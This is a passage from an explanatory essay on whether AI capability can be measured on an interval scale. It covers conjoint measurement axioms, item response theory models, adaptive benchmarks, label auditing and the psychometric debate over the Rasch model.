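The failure matters for claims about the pace of progress. Suppose S1, S2 and S3 came out a year apart, and we ask which year brought the larger gain. If we use X2 and X3 as the ruler, the gain from S2 to S3 more than makes up for the difference in difficulty (.80 against .75), while the gain from S1 to S2 does not (.55 against .60), so by this ruler progress accelerated. If we use X1 and X2, the gain from S1 to S2 more than makes up for the difference (.40 against .35), while the gain from S2 to S3 does not (.50 against .55), so by this ruler progress slowed down. Neither ruler is wrong, so the question has no general answer for these systems.

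If S3 had solved 65% of X1 instead of 50%, an additive scale would fit. For example, the systems could have abilities of 0, 2 and 5.5, and the item classes easiness values of 0, 1 and 4. The gain from S2 to S3 would then be larger than the gain from S1 to S2 on every additive scale that fits, so order alone would establish that progress accelerated on such a scale, but not by how much. Abilities of 0, 1.5 and 11 would also fit, with easiness values of 0, 1 and 10. The second gain is 1.75 times the first in the first example and about 6.3 times in the second.

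The theorem doesn't guarantee uniqueness here because a 3×3 table is too small to satisfy solvability. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* began the study of when a finite set of comparisons determines the scale. Strict inequalities only limit the sizes of the gaps, and fixing those sizes in a 3×3 table takes three independent ties. Adding systems and item classes generally narrows the range of possible sizes.

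A 3×3 table is also a weak test. Nine different rates that rise along every row and down every column can be ordered in 42 ways, and 36 of these satisfy double cancellation. An order picked at random from the 42 would therefore pass six times out of seven. A 5×5 table contains 100 different 3×3 tables, all of which must pass. Larger tables must also meet further conditions, such as triple cancellation, which the logician Dana Scott set out in 1964.

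### Testing the axioms on noisy data

The axioms apply to true success rates, but testers have only samples. If each of our three systems attempted each item class 100 times, the difference between two rates would typically have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Two of the three comparisons that violate double cancellation depend on differences of 5 points, so the violation could easily be due to chance. Each cell would need about 750 attempts for all three differences to be at least two standard errors, and more to detect the violation reliably.

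Another problem with testing people is that each person normally answers each item only once. Researchers therefore group people by total score and calculate the share of each group that solved each item. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* (Student and Read, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from a 20-item test. In it, 72% of people with a total score of 9 solve one item, but only 69% of people with a score of 14 do. Taken literally, this violates single cancellation, but in small groups a 3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

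George Karabatsos introduced a Bayesian way to deal with such noise in 2001. Karabatsos (2004) extended the approach to 16 axioms of choice and measurement, without first having to restate each one in terms of probabilities. Ben Domingue then revised the method for conjoint measurement, because the original was stricter than the theory requires. His version works as follows:

1. Make a table with a row for each total score and a column for each item.
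2. Draw 5,000 random sets of three rows and three columns.
3. For each set, estimate which true rates are plausible given the data, allowing only rates that satisfy single and double cancellation. This gives a 95% interval for each cell.
4. Count a violation wherever the observed rate falls outside its interval, and average the violations, giving more weight to scores that more people obtained.

*ConjointChecks* (Domingue, 2024) provides free software for these steps. *On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood* (Karabatsos, 2017) presents a single test of the whole hierarchy of cancellation axioms, not just double cancellation.

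The share of violations that Domingue's method produces is hard to interpret by itself. Student and Read simulated answers from the Rasch model, which satisfies the axioms by construction, and still found average shares of 3.2% to 19.9%, depending on the numbers of people and items and the spread of difficulty. One earlier study had treated anything above 5% as a failure, a cutoff that would reject many scales that satisfy the axioms.

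Student and Read instead fit the Rasch model to the real data, simulate 100 new data sets from the fitted model, and reject the interval scale if the real data have more violations than 95% of the simulated sets. They checked this method on simulated 50-item tests. In half of the tests, all items had the same discrimination, so the chance of success rose equally steeply with ability on each item. In the other half, discrimination varied widely, from 0.5 to 1.7. Such variation violates single cancellation, because one item can be easier than another for weak test-takers but harder for strong ones.

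| People | Rejected when the axioms held | Rejected when discrimination varied widely |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 97% |

With 250 people, then, passing the test is almost no evidence of an interval scale. Even with 1,000, the average share of violations was almost the same when discrimination varied only slightly, between 0.8 and 1.2, as when it didn't vary at all.

### Results on human tests

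The earliest test, by Perline, Wright and Wainer in 1979, used data on 490 people released on parole. According to Student and Read, the test found that the data did not satisfy the axioms, but it did not account for sampling error.

*Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* (Domingue, 2014) checked a reading assessment designed to support an equal-interval scale. The share of violations was more than twice that in comparable data simulated from the Rasch model. Student and Read examined 1,000 students' answers to 24 mathematics items from the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test and found 8.1% violations, while the 100 simulated data sets averaged 5.4% and never exceeded 6.9%. Their earlier simulations had shown that a test of this size would detect widely varying discrimination 98% of the time.

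The Swedish items had looked fine on the usual statistics for checking fit to the Rasch model, so those statistics are a poor substitute for testing the axioms. Two tests are too few to conclude that human ability has no interval scale, and a rejection doesn't show how distorted a scale is. Student and Read expect small violations to make little difference to many analyses, but they cite evidence that studies of growth over time can be quite sensitive to them. Such violations could therefore affect claims that AI progress has accelerated.

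### Cliff's question

In 1992 the psychologist Norman Cliff asked why psychologists had made so little use of axiomatic measurement theory, when it offered what their critics had said was impossible. He concluded that the revolution the theory might have started had not yet happened. Michell (2009), in *Quantitative psychology and the revolution in measurement theory*, begins with Cliff's conclusion and attributes the lack of a revolution to psychologists' acceptance of Stevens's broad definition of measurement.

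One of Cliff's explanations was that the mathematics is difficult. Another common explanation is that the axioms make no allowance for error, while psychological data contain a lot of it. *Is Error Fatal to Interval Measurement?* quotes Cliff's 1993 view that the evidence for interval scales from test data is "not compelling because of the amount of error involved". The Rasch school's reply compares this demand for empirical proof with Campbell's old argument against psychological measurement. But in 1996 Luce also regarded the problem of error as unsolved, and thought that solving it might require something quite different from the classical methods.

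The statistician Cosma Shalizi is more critical. He thinks the theory made it a scientific question whether a test measures a single quantitative attribute, and that psychologists conspicuously failed to investigate it.

Error is a weaker reason not to test now that researchers have Bayesian tests and free software, but testing is still rare. Student and Read checked the 67 works that cited Domingue's 2014 paper and found only a handful that applied his method. They suspect that many researchers didn't know how to interpret the percentage it produces. Another possible reason is that researchers have little to gain from a test that might show their scale is only ordinal, and journals rarely require one.

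### What a test on AI systems would need

Nobody appears to have published a test of the conjoint axioms on AI systems. The closest proposal is in *Artificiality's First Exam*, which suggests that future work compare ability with the computation used in training and in answering, to see whether ability's relationship with the logarithm of some combination of the two is additive.

AI systems are better subjects than people in one respect, because a tester can run a system on the same item a thousand times with no memory of earlier attempts. The tester can therefore estimate each system's success rate separately, without grouping systems by total score. A test of five systems on five item classes, with 1,000 attempts per combination, would take 25,000 attempts. That takes little compute for short questions but a lot for tasks that take hours.

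Every system must attempt every item class (a crossed design), with the same prompt, tools, time limit and marking. Otherwise, differences in conditions could look like a violation of the axioms or hide a real one. Results collected from different developers' announcements would rarely meet these requirements.

Items within a class should also be similar in difficulty. Suppose half the items in one class are trivial and half are impossible, so every system scores 50%. On a second class, made up of medium items, a weak system scores 20% and a strong one 80%. The mixed class is easier for the weak system and harder for the strong one, which violates single cancellation even if an additive scale fits every individual item. Testers could avoid this by using single items as classes, or by generating all the items in a class from the same template, such as multiplying two four-digit numbers. Success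 rates should stay well away from 0% and 100%, where different systems tie and comparing them gives no information.

The hardest requirement to meet is a supply of intermediate levels. To build a standard sequence, a tester needs a system that does exactly as well on the hard class as another does on the easier one, and released systems are often too far apart. Developers could fill the gaps with checkpoints, copies of a system saved at intervals during training. Anyone who can limit the computation a system uses on each attempt could treat different limits as different levels. A generator could also vary item difficulty in small steps, for example by adding digits to the numbers in a problem.

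Before running the test, testers should simulate it, as Student and Read recommend for human data. They could generate success rates with known violations and count how often the test detects them with the planned number of attempts. Then they could check single cancellation and, if it holds, double cancellation in every 3×3 part of the table, followed by the higher conditions.

Checkpoints from one training run would probably satisfy the axioms more easily than systems from different developers, because they share a design and most of their training data and so tend to have similar strengths. In the response matrix at the start, A solved item 4 and failed item 5, while C did the reverse. If repeated runs gave the same pattern, single cancellation would fail. It therefore makes sense to test one developer's checkpoints first and then add other developers' systems. If the axioms held within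 each group but failed when the groups were combined, each developer could measure its own progress in equal intervals, but no additive scale would cover all the systems on those items.

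## Item response theory: ability as a latent variable

Nobody has yet run the crossed experiment that a conjoint scale of AI capability would need, but benchmark results exist for thousands of AI systems, and item response theory works from such results. It treats ability (θ) as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a statistical model introduces to explain observed data.

### Three assumptions

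*Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) lists three core assumptions of the standard models:

- **Unidimensionality.** A single ability accounts for a system's answers to all items.
- **Monotonicity.** The chance of success on every item rises with ability.
- **Local independence.** Among systems of equal ability, success on one item doesn't change the chance of success on another.

Answers to different items usually correlate across a set of systems, because stronger systems do better on all of them. Local independence is the assumption that ability is the only reason for this correlation. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) lists common violations, such as items that paraphrase each other, share a passage or reward the same narrow trick. A language model usually has no memory of earlier items, but its answers can still depend on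 each other in other ways, because if it misreads a passage once, it will probably misread it again for the next item. If a benchmark contained every item twice and each system answered both copies the same way, an analysis that assumed local independence would count the evidence twice and report standard errors about 29% too small.

Truong and Koyejo point out that AI systems are often deterministic at temperature zero, where they always pick the likeliest next word. Such a system either always solves a given item or never does, so a 70% "chance of success" can only mean that it solves about 70% of the items with the same difficulty and discrimination.

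### The logistic models

The Rasch model, or one-parameter logistic model, uses only the gap between ability and difficulty:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

The two-parameter model multiplies the gap by the item's discrimination, a:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The three-parameter model adds a floor, c, for items that a system can get right by guessing:

$$P=c+\frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

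With four answer options, c might be about 0.25. The table shows the chance of success for several gaps.

| θ − b | Rasch | a = 0.5 | a = 2 | a = 1, c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 27% | 2% | 34% |
| −1 | 27% | 38% | 12% | 45% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 88% | 80% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 98% | 91% |

In the Rasch model, the odds of success are e^(θ−b). If one system's ability is higher than another's by 1, its odds are about 2.7 times as high on every item, because the difficulty cancels out of the comparison. Georg Rasch, the Danish mathematician who published the model in 1960, called this property specific objectivity. If it holds, testers can compare systems that answered different items, as long as the items' difficulties are already on a common scale. (Whether it also gives θ equal intervals is disputed.)

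Items with different discriminations, like those in the columns for a = 0.5 and a = 2, violate single cancellation, as they did in Student and Read's simulations. Rasch's followers regard items that don't fit the Rasch model as faulty and remove them. Other psychometricians keep them and use the two-parameter model.

### Estimation from a response matrix

Under local independence, the probability of a whole response matrix is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. The software searches for the abilities and item parameters that make the observed matrix most probable. In the Rasch model, it raises a system's θ if the system has solved more items than its current θ predicts, and raises an item's b if fewer systems have solved the item than predicted. It stops when the predicted totals match the actual ones.

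A system that solves every item has no finite ability estimate, because the predicted total is below the maximum at any finite ability. Researchers can get a finite estimate by assuming in advance that extreme abilities are unlikely.

Estimating abilities and item difficulties together can bias the difficulties when each system answers only a few items, and adding more systems doesn't remove the bias. Truong and Koyejo consider the bias small for benchmarks with more than 100 items. The two main alternatives are conditional and marginal estimation. Conditional estimation, which works only for the Rasch model, uses which items were solved by systems with the same total score, so the abilities cancel out of the equations. Marginal estimation assumes that abilities follow some distribution, usually a normal one, and averages over it.

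Software written for human tests can fail on benchmark data. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 2,211 systems on six benchmarks. A standard package for marginal estimation failed to converge on four of the benchmarks. Their own method worked on all six and was 41 to 86 times as fast as the quickest alternative.

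The data also do not determine the scale's origin or unit, so analysts set both by convention. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. In the two-parameter model, so does doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, gave a reference group of systems a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On this scale, an ability of 1.5 is 1.5 standard deviations above the group's average, and refitting the model with a weaker reference group would raise the number. An ability of 0 is only the group's average, so θ is not a ratio scale.

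### Equal scores, different abilities

In the response matrix at the start, systems B and C each solved three of the five items. B solved items 1, 2 and 3, and C solved items 1, 2 and 5. Suppose earlier tests on many other systems gave the five items difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The Rasch model then assigns both B and C an ability of 0.59.

The logarithm of the probability of a system's answers shows why. Let u be 1 for each item the system solved and 0 for each item it failed:

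$$\log L=\theta\sum_j a_j u_j-\sum_j a_j b_j u_j-\sum_j\log\left(1+e^{a_j(\theta-b_j)}\right)$$

Only the first term contains both θ and the answers. The best estimate of θ therefore depends on the answers only through the sum of the discriminations of the solved items. In the Rasch model every discrimination is 1, so this sum is the number of items solved.

In the Rasch model, C gets no extra credit for solving the hardest item. Since B and C have the same total, C must also have failed an easier item that B solved, and the effects of these two differences on the ability estimate cancel exactly.

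Now suppose that the items have discriminations of 1, 1, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. B's sum is 3.5 and C's is 2.5, so the two-parameter model ranks B higher, with an ability of 0.71 against −0.24. Item 5 counts for little because, in the earlier tests, strong systems solved it only slightly more often than weak ones. If item 5 requires a skill that few of those systems had, the model will attribute C's success on it mostly to chance, even though C has the skill.

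*Position* (2025) warns that such differences are easy to misread when evaluators don't specify whether "capability" means accuracy or θ. Truong and Koyejo say that an average score contains all the information about ability only if the Rasch model holds. In the three-parameter model, the credit for a correct answer also depends on the system's ability. A weak system gets almost no credit for answering a hard item correctly, because it probably guessed.

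### How informative an item is

Items that nearly every system solves, or nearly every system fails, do little to distinguish one system from another. In the two-parameter model, an item's information about a system is

$$I(\theta)=a^2P(1-P)$$

An item's information is highest, at a²/4, when its difficulty equals the system's ability, where a is the item's discrimination. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard error of an ability estimate as approximately one divided by the square root of the items' summed information.

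For example, 100 items with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty equal to the system's ability give a standard error of 0.2. If the items are 3 units too easy, the system solves 95% of them and the standard error is 0.47. Reducing it to 0.2 would take about 550 items of that difficulty. An adaptive test avoids this waste by re-estimating ability after each answer and then choosing the item with the most information at that estimate.

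### Adaptive tests for AI systems

In 2016, John Lalor and colleagues used item response theory to build a test for language-processing systems. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applied the theory to programs that play video games, with the games as items.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, made adaptive versions of six popular benchmarks. They fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark, using 102 systems. Then they tested six other systems at 61 to 94 training checkpoints each, and compared accuracy on random items, ability estimated from random items, and ability estimated from adaptively chosen items.

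| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random items | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Ability, random items | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Ability, adaptive items | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Rank error is how far a checkpoint's rank on one benchmark is from its rank by accuracy on another benchmark for the same capability. Fluctuation is how much the score moves up and down between checkpoints, relative to its overall gain. With 500 items, the method ranked checkpoints barely better than plain accuracy did, so it helps with ranking mainly when tests are short. It still reduced fluctuation with 500 items, because of how it chose them. Earlier critics had said that item response methods made scores less stable, and Hofmann and colleagues confirmed this for methods that give every system the same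 reduced set of items.

The adaptive test also selected fewer mislabelled items, because these tend to have low discrimination. On average, a random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled items, and an adaptive set contained 0.01.

The test's main weakness is at the top of the scale. All items that none of the 102 systems solved get the same maximum difficulty, so the test can't rank those items by difficulty when it is given to a stronger new system. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the item response model regularly.

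### Predicting the results of larger systems

Developers often train small systems to predict which data would work best for a larger one. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether ability estimates improve these predictions. They used 6,612 checkpoints of systems trained on 25 data mixtures, and 37,682 items from ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They calibrated the items using systems trained on five of the mixtures, and estimated the ability of systems trained on the other 20 from only 50 items per benchmark.

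Ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. The researchers extended this line to systems with one billion parameters and converted the predicted abilities into expected scores. They counted how often these scores correctly predicted which of two data mixtures would produce the more accurate system.

The best version of the method was more reliable than the best traditional one, which extrapolates average scores, on four benchmarks. It matched the traditional method on three and found no useful trend on the remaining three. Truong and colleagues attribute these failures to items that are too alike in difficulty and discrimination. This explanation seems incomplete, because similar items can still be very informative if they discriminate well and their difficulty is close to the systems' abilities.

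Abilities estimated from ARC Easy, a set of easy science questions, predicted how scores on the harder ARC Challenge would grow with computation. An average score on ARC Easy can't do this by itself, because it contains no information about how difficult the ARC Challenge questions are.

### Finding faulty items

If an answer key is wrong, stronger systems tend to disagree with it more often than weaker ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern to search for errors in 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They estimated the abilities of 114 systems from items that fitted the overall ranking, then held those estimates fixed.

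Next they used a four-parameter model, which adds a ceiling, the chance that an arbitrarily strong system gives the listed answer. They fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling set to 1 and once with it set to 0. They flagged an item if the fit with a ceiling of 0 was better, meaning that the chance of giving the listed answer fell as ability rose.

An AI system that combined the judgments of several others classified 95% of the 200 most suspicious items as mislabelled. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten best systems' answers differ from the key, reached 91.5%, so most of the signal doesn't depend on the four-parameter model. The 95% may be too high, because if strong systems make the same mistake, they could both cause an item to be flagged and confirm that it is mislabelled.

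The audit also found that one reward model, an AI system that scores other systems' answers, agreed with 78% of the answer keys that the method had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen the benchmark data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

### Using answer probabilities

A person's answer to a multiple-choice item is right or wrong, but many language models also provide the probability they give to each option, which contains more information. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, probabilities from two systems were enough to recover the item difficulties in a Rasch model almost perfectly, while right and wrong answers required at least 64 systems. But the task was easy because the simulated probabilities followed the Rasch curve with almost no noise. The log-odds of success are then almost exactly ability minus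 difficulty (θ − b), so the differences in difficulty between all the items can be calculated from a single system's probabilities.

Takayama and Shimizu combined right-or-wrong answers and probabilities in one two-parameter model, which treats a probability of 0.7 as seven tenths of a correct answer. In their simulations, when they started with right-or-wrong answers from 100 systems, adding probabilities from 50 more systems improved the item estimates slightly more than adding right-or-wrong answers from another 100. When they started instead with probabilities from 100 systems, adding right-or-wrong answers from other systems at first made the estimates worse, because the method gave these noisier data the same weight as the probabilities.

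They then applied the method to MMLU, using probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open systems, and right and wrong answers from HELM. The data covered 6,544 entries, of which only 22 were in both sources. For those 22, the HELM answers tended to give higher ability estimates. Much of the difference probably comes from the format, since the two formats measure different things even when one model combines them. A system that gives the correct option a probability of 60% on every item averages 60% when scored by probability, but 100% when scored on right and wrong answers if it always picks the most likely option.

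Discrimination also varied by subject, averaging about twelve times as high for high school government and politics as for high school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 items had none. Under the leaderboard's format, systems had to answer without first working out a solution, which may be why the mathematics items separated them so poorly.

### Few systems, many of them related

Psychometricians can calibrate a test on thousands of people who answer independently. According to Truong and colleagues, a sample of 100 people is typically too small for item response theory, yet Hofmann and colleagues calibrated their items on only 102 systems. Asking each system the same item many times reduces the noise in its answers, but Takayama and Shimizu note that it doesn't add independent systems. In their simulations, the error in an item's parameters fell with the square root of the number of systems,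 so halving the error required four times as many systems.

Many of the available systems are also built from the same few base systems. If ten of them are lightly modified copies that make the same mistakes, the software treats them as ten independent observations, although they provide little more information than one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two systems both err, they pick the same wrong option substantially more often if they share a developer or base architecture. The overlap was also greater among more accurate systems.

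*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) tested local independence more directly by looking for patterns that remained after fitting a two-parameter model. Of 276 pairs of systems, the two pairs with the most correlated leftover errors were one within the Phi family and one within the Llama family. Takayama and Shimizu also found that, in government and politics, systems derived from Mistral's formed a separate band, with different average scores from other systems of the same estimated ability.

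By contrast, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that among 15 small systems that estimated quantities, those from the same family did not make distinguishably more similar errors. The systems' errors on the same items correlated at about 0.65 on average, by measures that limit the influence of extreme values. The two results are compatible. An item response model attributes a mistake that all systems make to the item's difficulty, which is harmless when comparing those systems, whereas mistakes that only some systems share violate local independence.

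Removing near-duplicates helps, and Land and Bikel selected their 114 systems so that the correlation between any two systems' right and wrong answers was below 0.8. But the highest remaining correlation was 0.78, so their systems were still far from independent. If one family dominates a sample, the items it happens to fail will look hard in general, and an adaptive test will apply that error to every new system.

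### Propensities

Developers also want to measure propensities, which are behavioral tendencies such as avoiding risk. More of a propensity isn't always better, so the assumption of monotonicity can fail. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, $15. A reckless system would choose the $500 gamble, and an overly cautious one would take the $10. The two-parameter model would give both a low θ for failing the item, although their attitudes to risk are opposite.

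The paper replaces the single difficulty with a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and multiplies two logistic curves:

$$P=A\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b_1)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(b_2-\theta)}}$$

The chance of success is highest midway between the limits and falls on both sides. The constant A makes the peak equal to 1, and an adjustment to a keeps the chance at each limit close to 50%. If b₂ is infinitely high, no amount of the trait is too much, and the formula becomes the two-parameter model. Psychologists have long used similar "unfolding" models to measure attitudes.

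Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 set the limits for each item, and pushed systems from six families towards either extreme of four propensities, including risk aversion and extraversion. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining them with capabilities gave better predictions than either alone. The researchers made their propensity items easy so that systems would rarely fail for lack of capability. They expect other factors to obscure most of the effect on ordinary benchmarks.

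Testers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing what they score. If they record whether a system takes the certain $10 instead of whether it makes the best choice, the probability of taking it should rise steadily with risk aversion, and the ordinary models apply again. The resulting θ would measure risk aversion, but to predict success from it, testers would still need to know how much risk aversion each task calls for.

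## Whether item response models measure on an interval scale

A fitted item response model gives every system an ability, and the difference between two abilities can be read as the size of one system's lead over the other. Psychometricians have long disagreed about whether such differences are meaningful. Adroher, Prodinger and colleagues (2018), in *All metrics are equal*, reviewed how papers on test theory use the word "metric" and found three incompatible views: that only the Rasch model can provide interval measures, that all item response models can, and that none can.

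Value-added assessment in education, which judges schools and policies by how much students' scores rise, assumes that equal gains represent equal amounts of learning at every point on the scale. Ballou (2008) writes in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* that item response scores have this property only if students and items form an additive conjoint structure, which is difficult to confirm. Anyone who uses θ to show that AI progress has accelerated relies on the same property.

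### What cancels in the Rasch model

The case for equal intervals starts from the Rasch model's formula for the log-odds of success:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\theta-b$$

Suppose one system has an ability of 0 and another an ability of 1. On an item of difficulty 0, their chances of success are 50% and 73%, a difference of 23 percentage points. On an item of difficulty 3, they are 5% and 12%, a difference of 7 points. In log-odds, the difference is 1 on every item.

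Rasch describes how he came to this idea in *On Specific Objectivity*. In 1951 the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know how reading ability had developed in 125 young people who had struggled with reading at school. They had read harder texts as they improved, so their error counts from different years weren't comparable. (AI developers have the same problem when they replace benchmarks that have become too easy.) Rasch treated the expected number of errors as the product of one number for the reader and one for the text. In 1959 he explained the method to the economist Ragnar Frisch, who was astonished that the reader's number had dropped out of one of the equations. Some days later, Rasch realized why this was important and began looking for all the models with the same property.

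For right and wrong answers, it works as follows. Suppose a system solves exactly one of two items, i and j. The chance that it solved i is

$$\frac{P_i(1-P_j)}{P_i(1-P_j)+P_j(1-P_i)}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,b_i-b_j}}$$

Under the Rasch model, if a system solves exactly one of items i and j, the chance that it solved i depends only on the difference in difficulty between the items, not on the system's ability. If j is harder than i by 1 logit, that chance is 73%. A tester can therefore take the systems that solved only one of the two items and estimate the difference in difficulty from the proportion that solved i. Likewise, if exactly one of systems A and B solves an item, the chance that it was A depends only on the difference between their abilities, not on the item.

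This is what Rasch meant by specific objectivity. Without it, he wrote, conclusions about people would depend on which items the tester chose and who else was compared. The total score also contains all the information about ability, which is why systems B and C in the response matrix got the same θ.

Rasch's followers conclude that a difference of 1 in θ is the same amount of ability anywhere on the scale, because it always has the same effect on the log-odds. *Observations are Always Ordinal; Measurements, however, Must be Interval* calls the Rasch model the "necessary and sufficient means" of turning ordinal counts into linear measures.

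### Bradley-Terry and Elo ratings

The chance that A was the one to solve the item is 1/(1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A)). This is also the Bradley-Terry model, which researchers fit to votes between AI systems' answers. If each system has a strength π = e^θ, the model becomes

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+\pi_B}$$

Chess Elo ratings use the same curve as the Rasch model, in different units. In the Rasch model, the opponent is an item, which a system beats by solving it. In Elo, the chance that A wins is 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), so a 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1, and one unit of θ is about 174 points. A 100-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning, whether the ratings are 1,000 and 1,100 or 2,000 and 2,100.

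These ratings imply that odds multiply, which testers can check. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case, so A must beat C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Xing's cyclic remainder in the Chatbot Arena votes came from small departures from this rule.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post about scales of AI progress, points out that Bradley-Terry strengths can even form a ratio scale of winning odds. Doubling a player's strength doubles its odds against every opponent, and a player with a strength of zero always loses. But this scale measures winning, which is not quite the same as being good at the game. The best chess programs never lose to people, largely because they avoid clear mistakes, and we might hesitate to call them infinitely better at chess. The difference is larger outside games. A system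 that beats another at 1,000 to 1 in coding contests isn't necessarily 1,000 times better at coding.

### Perline, Wright and Wainer's test

In *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, Perline, Wright and Wainer wanted to show that the Rasch model was a practical form of conjoint measurement. The Rasch model makes success rates additive by converting them to log-odds, but conjoint theory allows any increasing transformation. They had a program search for the one that made the data most nearly additive, and compared the resulting scales with those from the Rasch model.

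They used two data sets. The parole data had nine yes-or-no items about each person's history and plans. Rasch's data had 1,094 Danish military recruits' answers to part of an intelligence test. The two methods' ability estimates correlated at 0.997 for the parole data and 0.990 for the recruits. Yet double cancellation failed in 24% of the parole comparisons that tested it properly, and in 11% of those for the recruits.

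The correlations are weak evidence of equal intervals. The parole analysis had only eight groups, people with total scores of 1 to 8, and almost any two increasing series of eight numbers correlate strongly. For example, the scores 1 to 8 correlate at about 0.995 with the log-odds of the same scores out of nine, so a correlation of 0.997 barely distinguishes a logistic scale from a count of items. Grouping people by total score also presupposes the Rasch model, as Perline and colleagues acknowledge. The violations are hard to interpret too, because nobody compared them with the number expected by chance. The paper makes the mathematical connection clear, but its data don't establish that either test had equal intervals.

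### Stretching the scale

The main argument against equal intervals is that other spacings fit the data equally well. We can replace every ability θ with ω = g(θ), where g is any increasing function, and redraw each item's curve so that a system at ω has the same chance of success as it had at θ. Every prediction stays the same, so no set of answers can be evidence for one version over the other.

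Van der Linden (1993), in *Measurement Scale in the Rasch Model*, concludes that ability in the Rasch model is only ordinal. If we allow only transformations that keep the formula in its usual form, we can add a constant to every ability and difficulty but can't change the unit, so the scale seems to have an absolute unit. If we write the model differently, the zero seems absolute instead. To avoid this dependence on how the model is written, Van der Linden considers all transformations that leave the fit intact, which are all the increasing ones.

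Suppose three systems, released a year apart, score 50%, 73% and 95% on the same test. We need a link function to convert these scores into abilities. The table compares the two gains in ability, from one system to the next, under five link functions.

| Link function | Step from 50% to 73% | Step from 73% to 95% | Second step ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 23 points | 22 points | 0.96 |
| Complementary log-log (asymmetric) | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.3 |
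| Normal | 0.61 | 1.03 | 1.7 |
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.95 | 2.0 |
| Cauchy (approaches 0% and 100% very slowly) | 0.88 | 5.43 | 6.2 |

Progress slowed slightly with a linear link, but its speed doubled with a logistic link. All five links reproduce the three scores perfectly, so the shape of the link alone determines the intervals.

A second test can narrow the choice if we assume that both tests have the same curve and differ only in difficulty. Suppose the same systems score 10%, 23% and 68% on a harder test. The logistic steps are then 0.99 and 1.96, almost the same as before. The linear steps are 13 and 45 points, compared with 23 and 22 on the first test, so we can rule out the linear link. The normal link is harder to rule out. Starting from 10%, it predicts scores of about 25% and 64% for the other two systems. These are only 2 and 4 points from the actual scores, so the tests would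 need many hundreds of items to distinguish the normal link from the logistic. On real benchmark data, other links can fit just as well as the logistic, according to the post on scales of AI progress.

Whether θ has equal intervals depends on whether all items must share one curve, shifted left or right by difficulty. If they must, then with enough systems and items only one spacing of θ fits, apart from the choice of zero and unit, which is the same uniqueness result as in conjoint measurement. If each item can have its own curve, any spacing of θ fits equally well.

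Preferring the spacing with a shared curve is still a convention, as van der Linden could reply, since the other spacings make the same predictions. The same is true of length. We could replace every length x with eˣ and say that laying rods end to end multiplies their numbers, and no observation would contradict us. If that doesn't make length ordinal, the existence of rival spacings can't by itself make θ ordinal. Whether a spacing with a shared curve exists is a separate question that only data can settle.

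Psychometricians have sometimes changed the spacing of the ability scale for convenience. In *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, Lord (1974) found in six data sets that harder items tended to have higher discrimination. He considered this correlation unpleasant and showed that a suitable transformation of the scale would remove it. On a strict Rasch view, he should instead have asked whether the items belonged on one scale.

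In the 2019 dissertation *Rasch and Rationality*, Freund asks what scale type an attribute has if it behaves as a given model predicts, and so reaches the opposite conclusion from van der Linden. Freund argues that the attribute has a ratio scale under the Rasch model and an interval scale under the two-parameter model. In the two-parameter model, both the zero and the unit of θ are arbitrary. The Rasch model fixes every discrimination at 1, so only the zero is arbitrary. Moving that zero multiplies every strength e^θ by the same factor, as changing the unit does on a ratio scale.

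But the ratios between strengths depend on how we write the formula. If we define strength as the square root of e^θ and square the strengths in the formula, the predictions don't change, but a system with four times the odds is twice as strong instead of four times. Freund and van der Linden can agree on the mathematics and still disagree about the scale type, because only Freund takes the form of the model as given.

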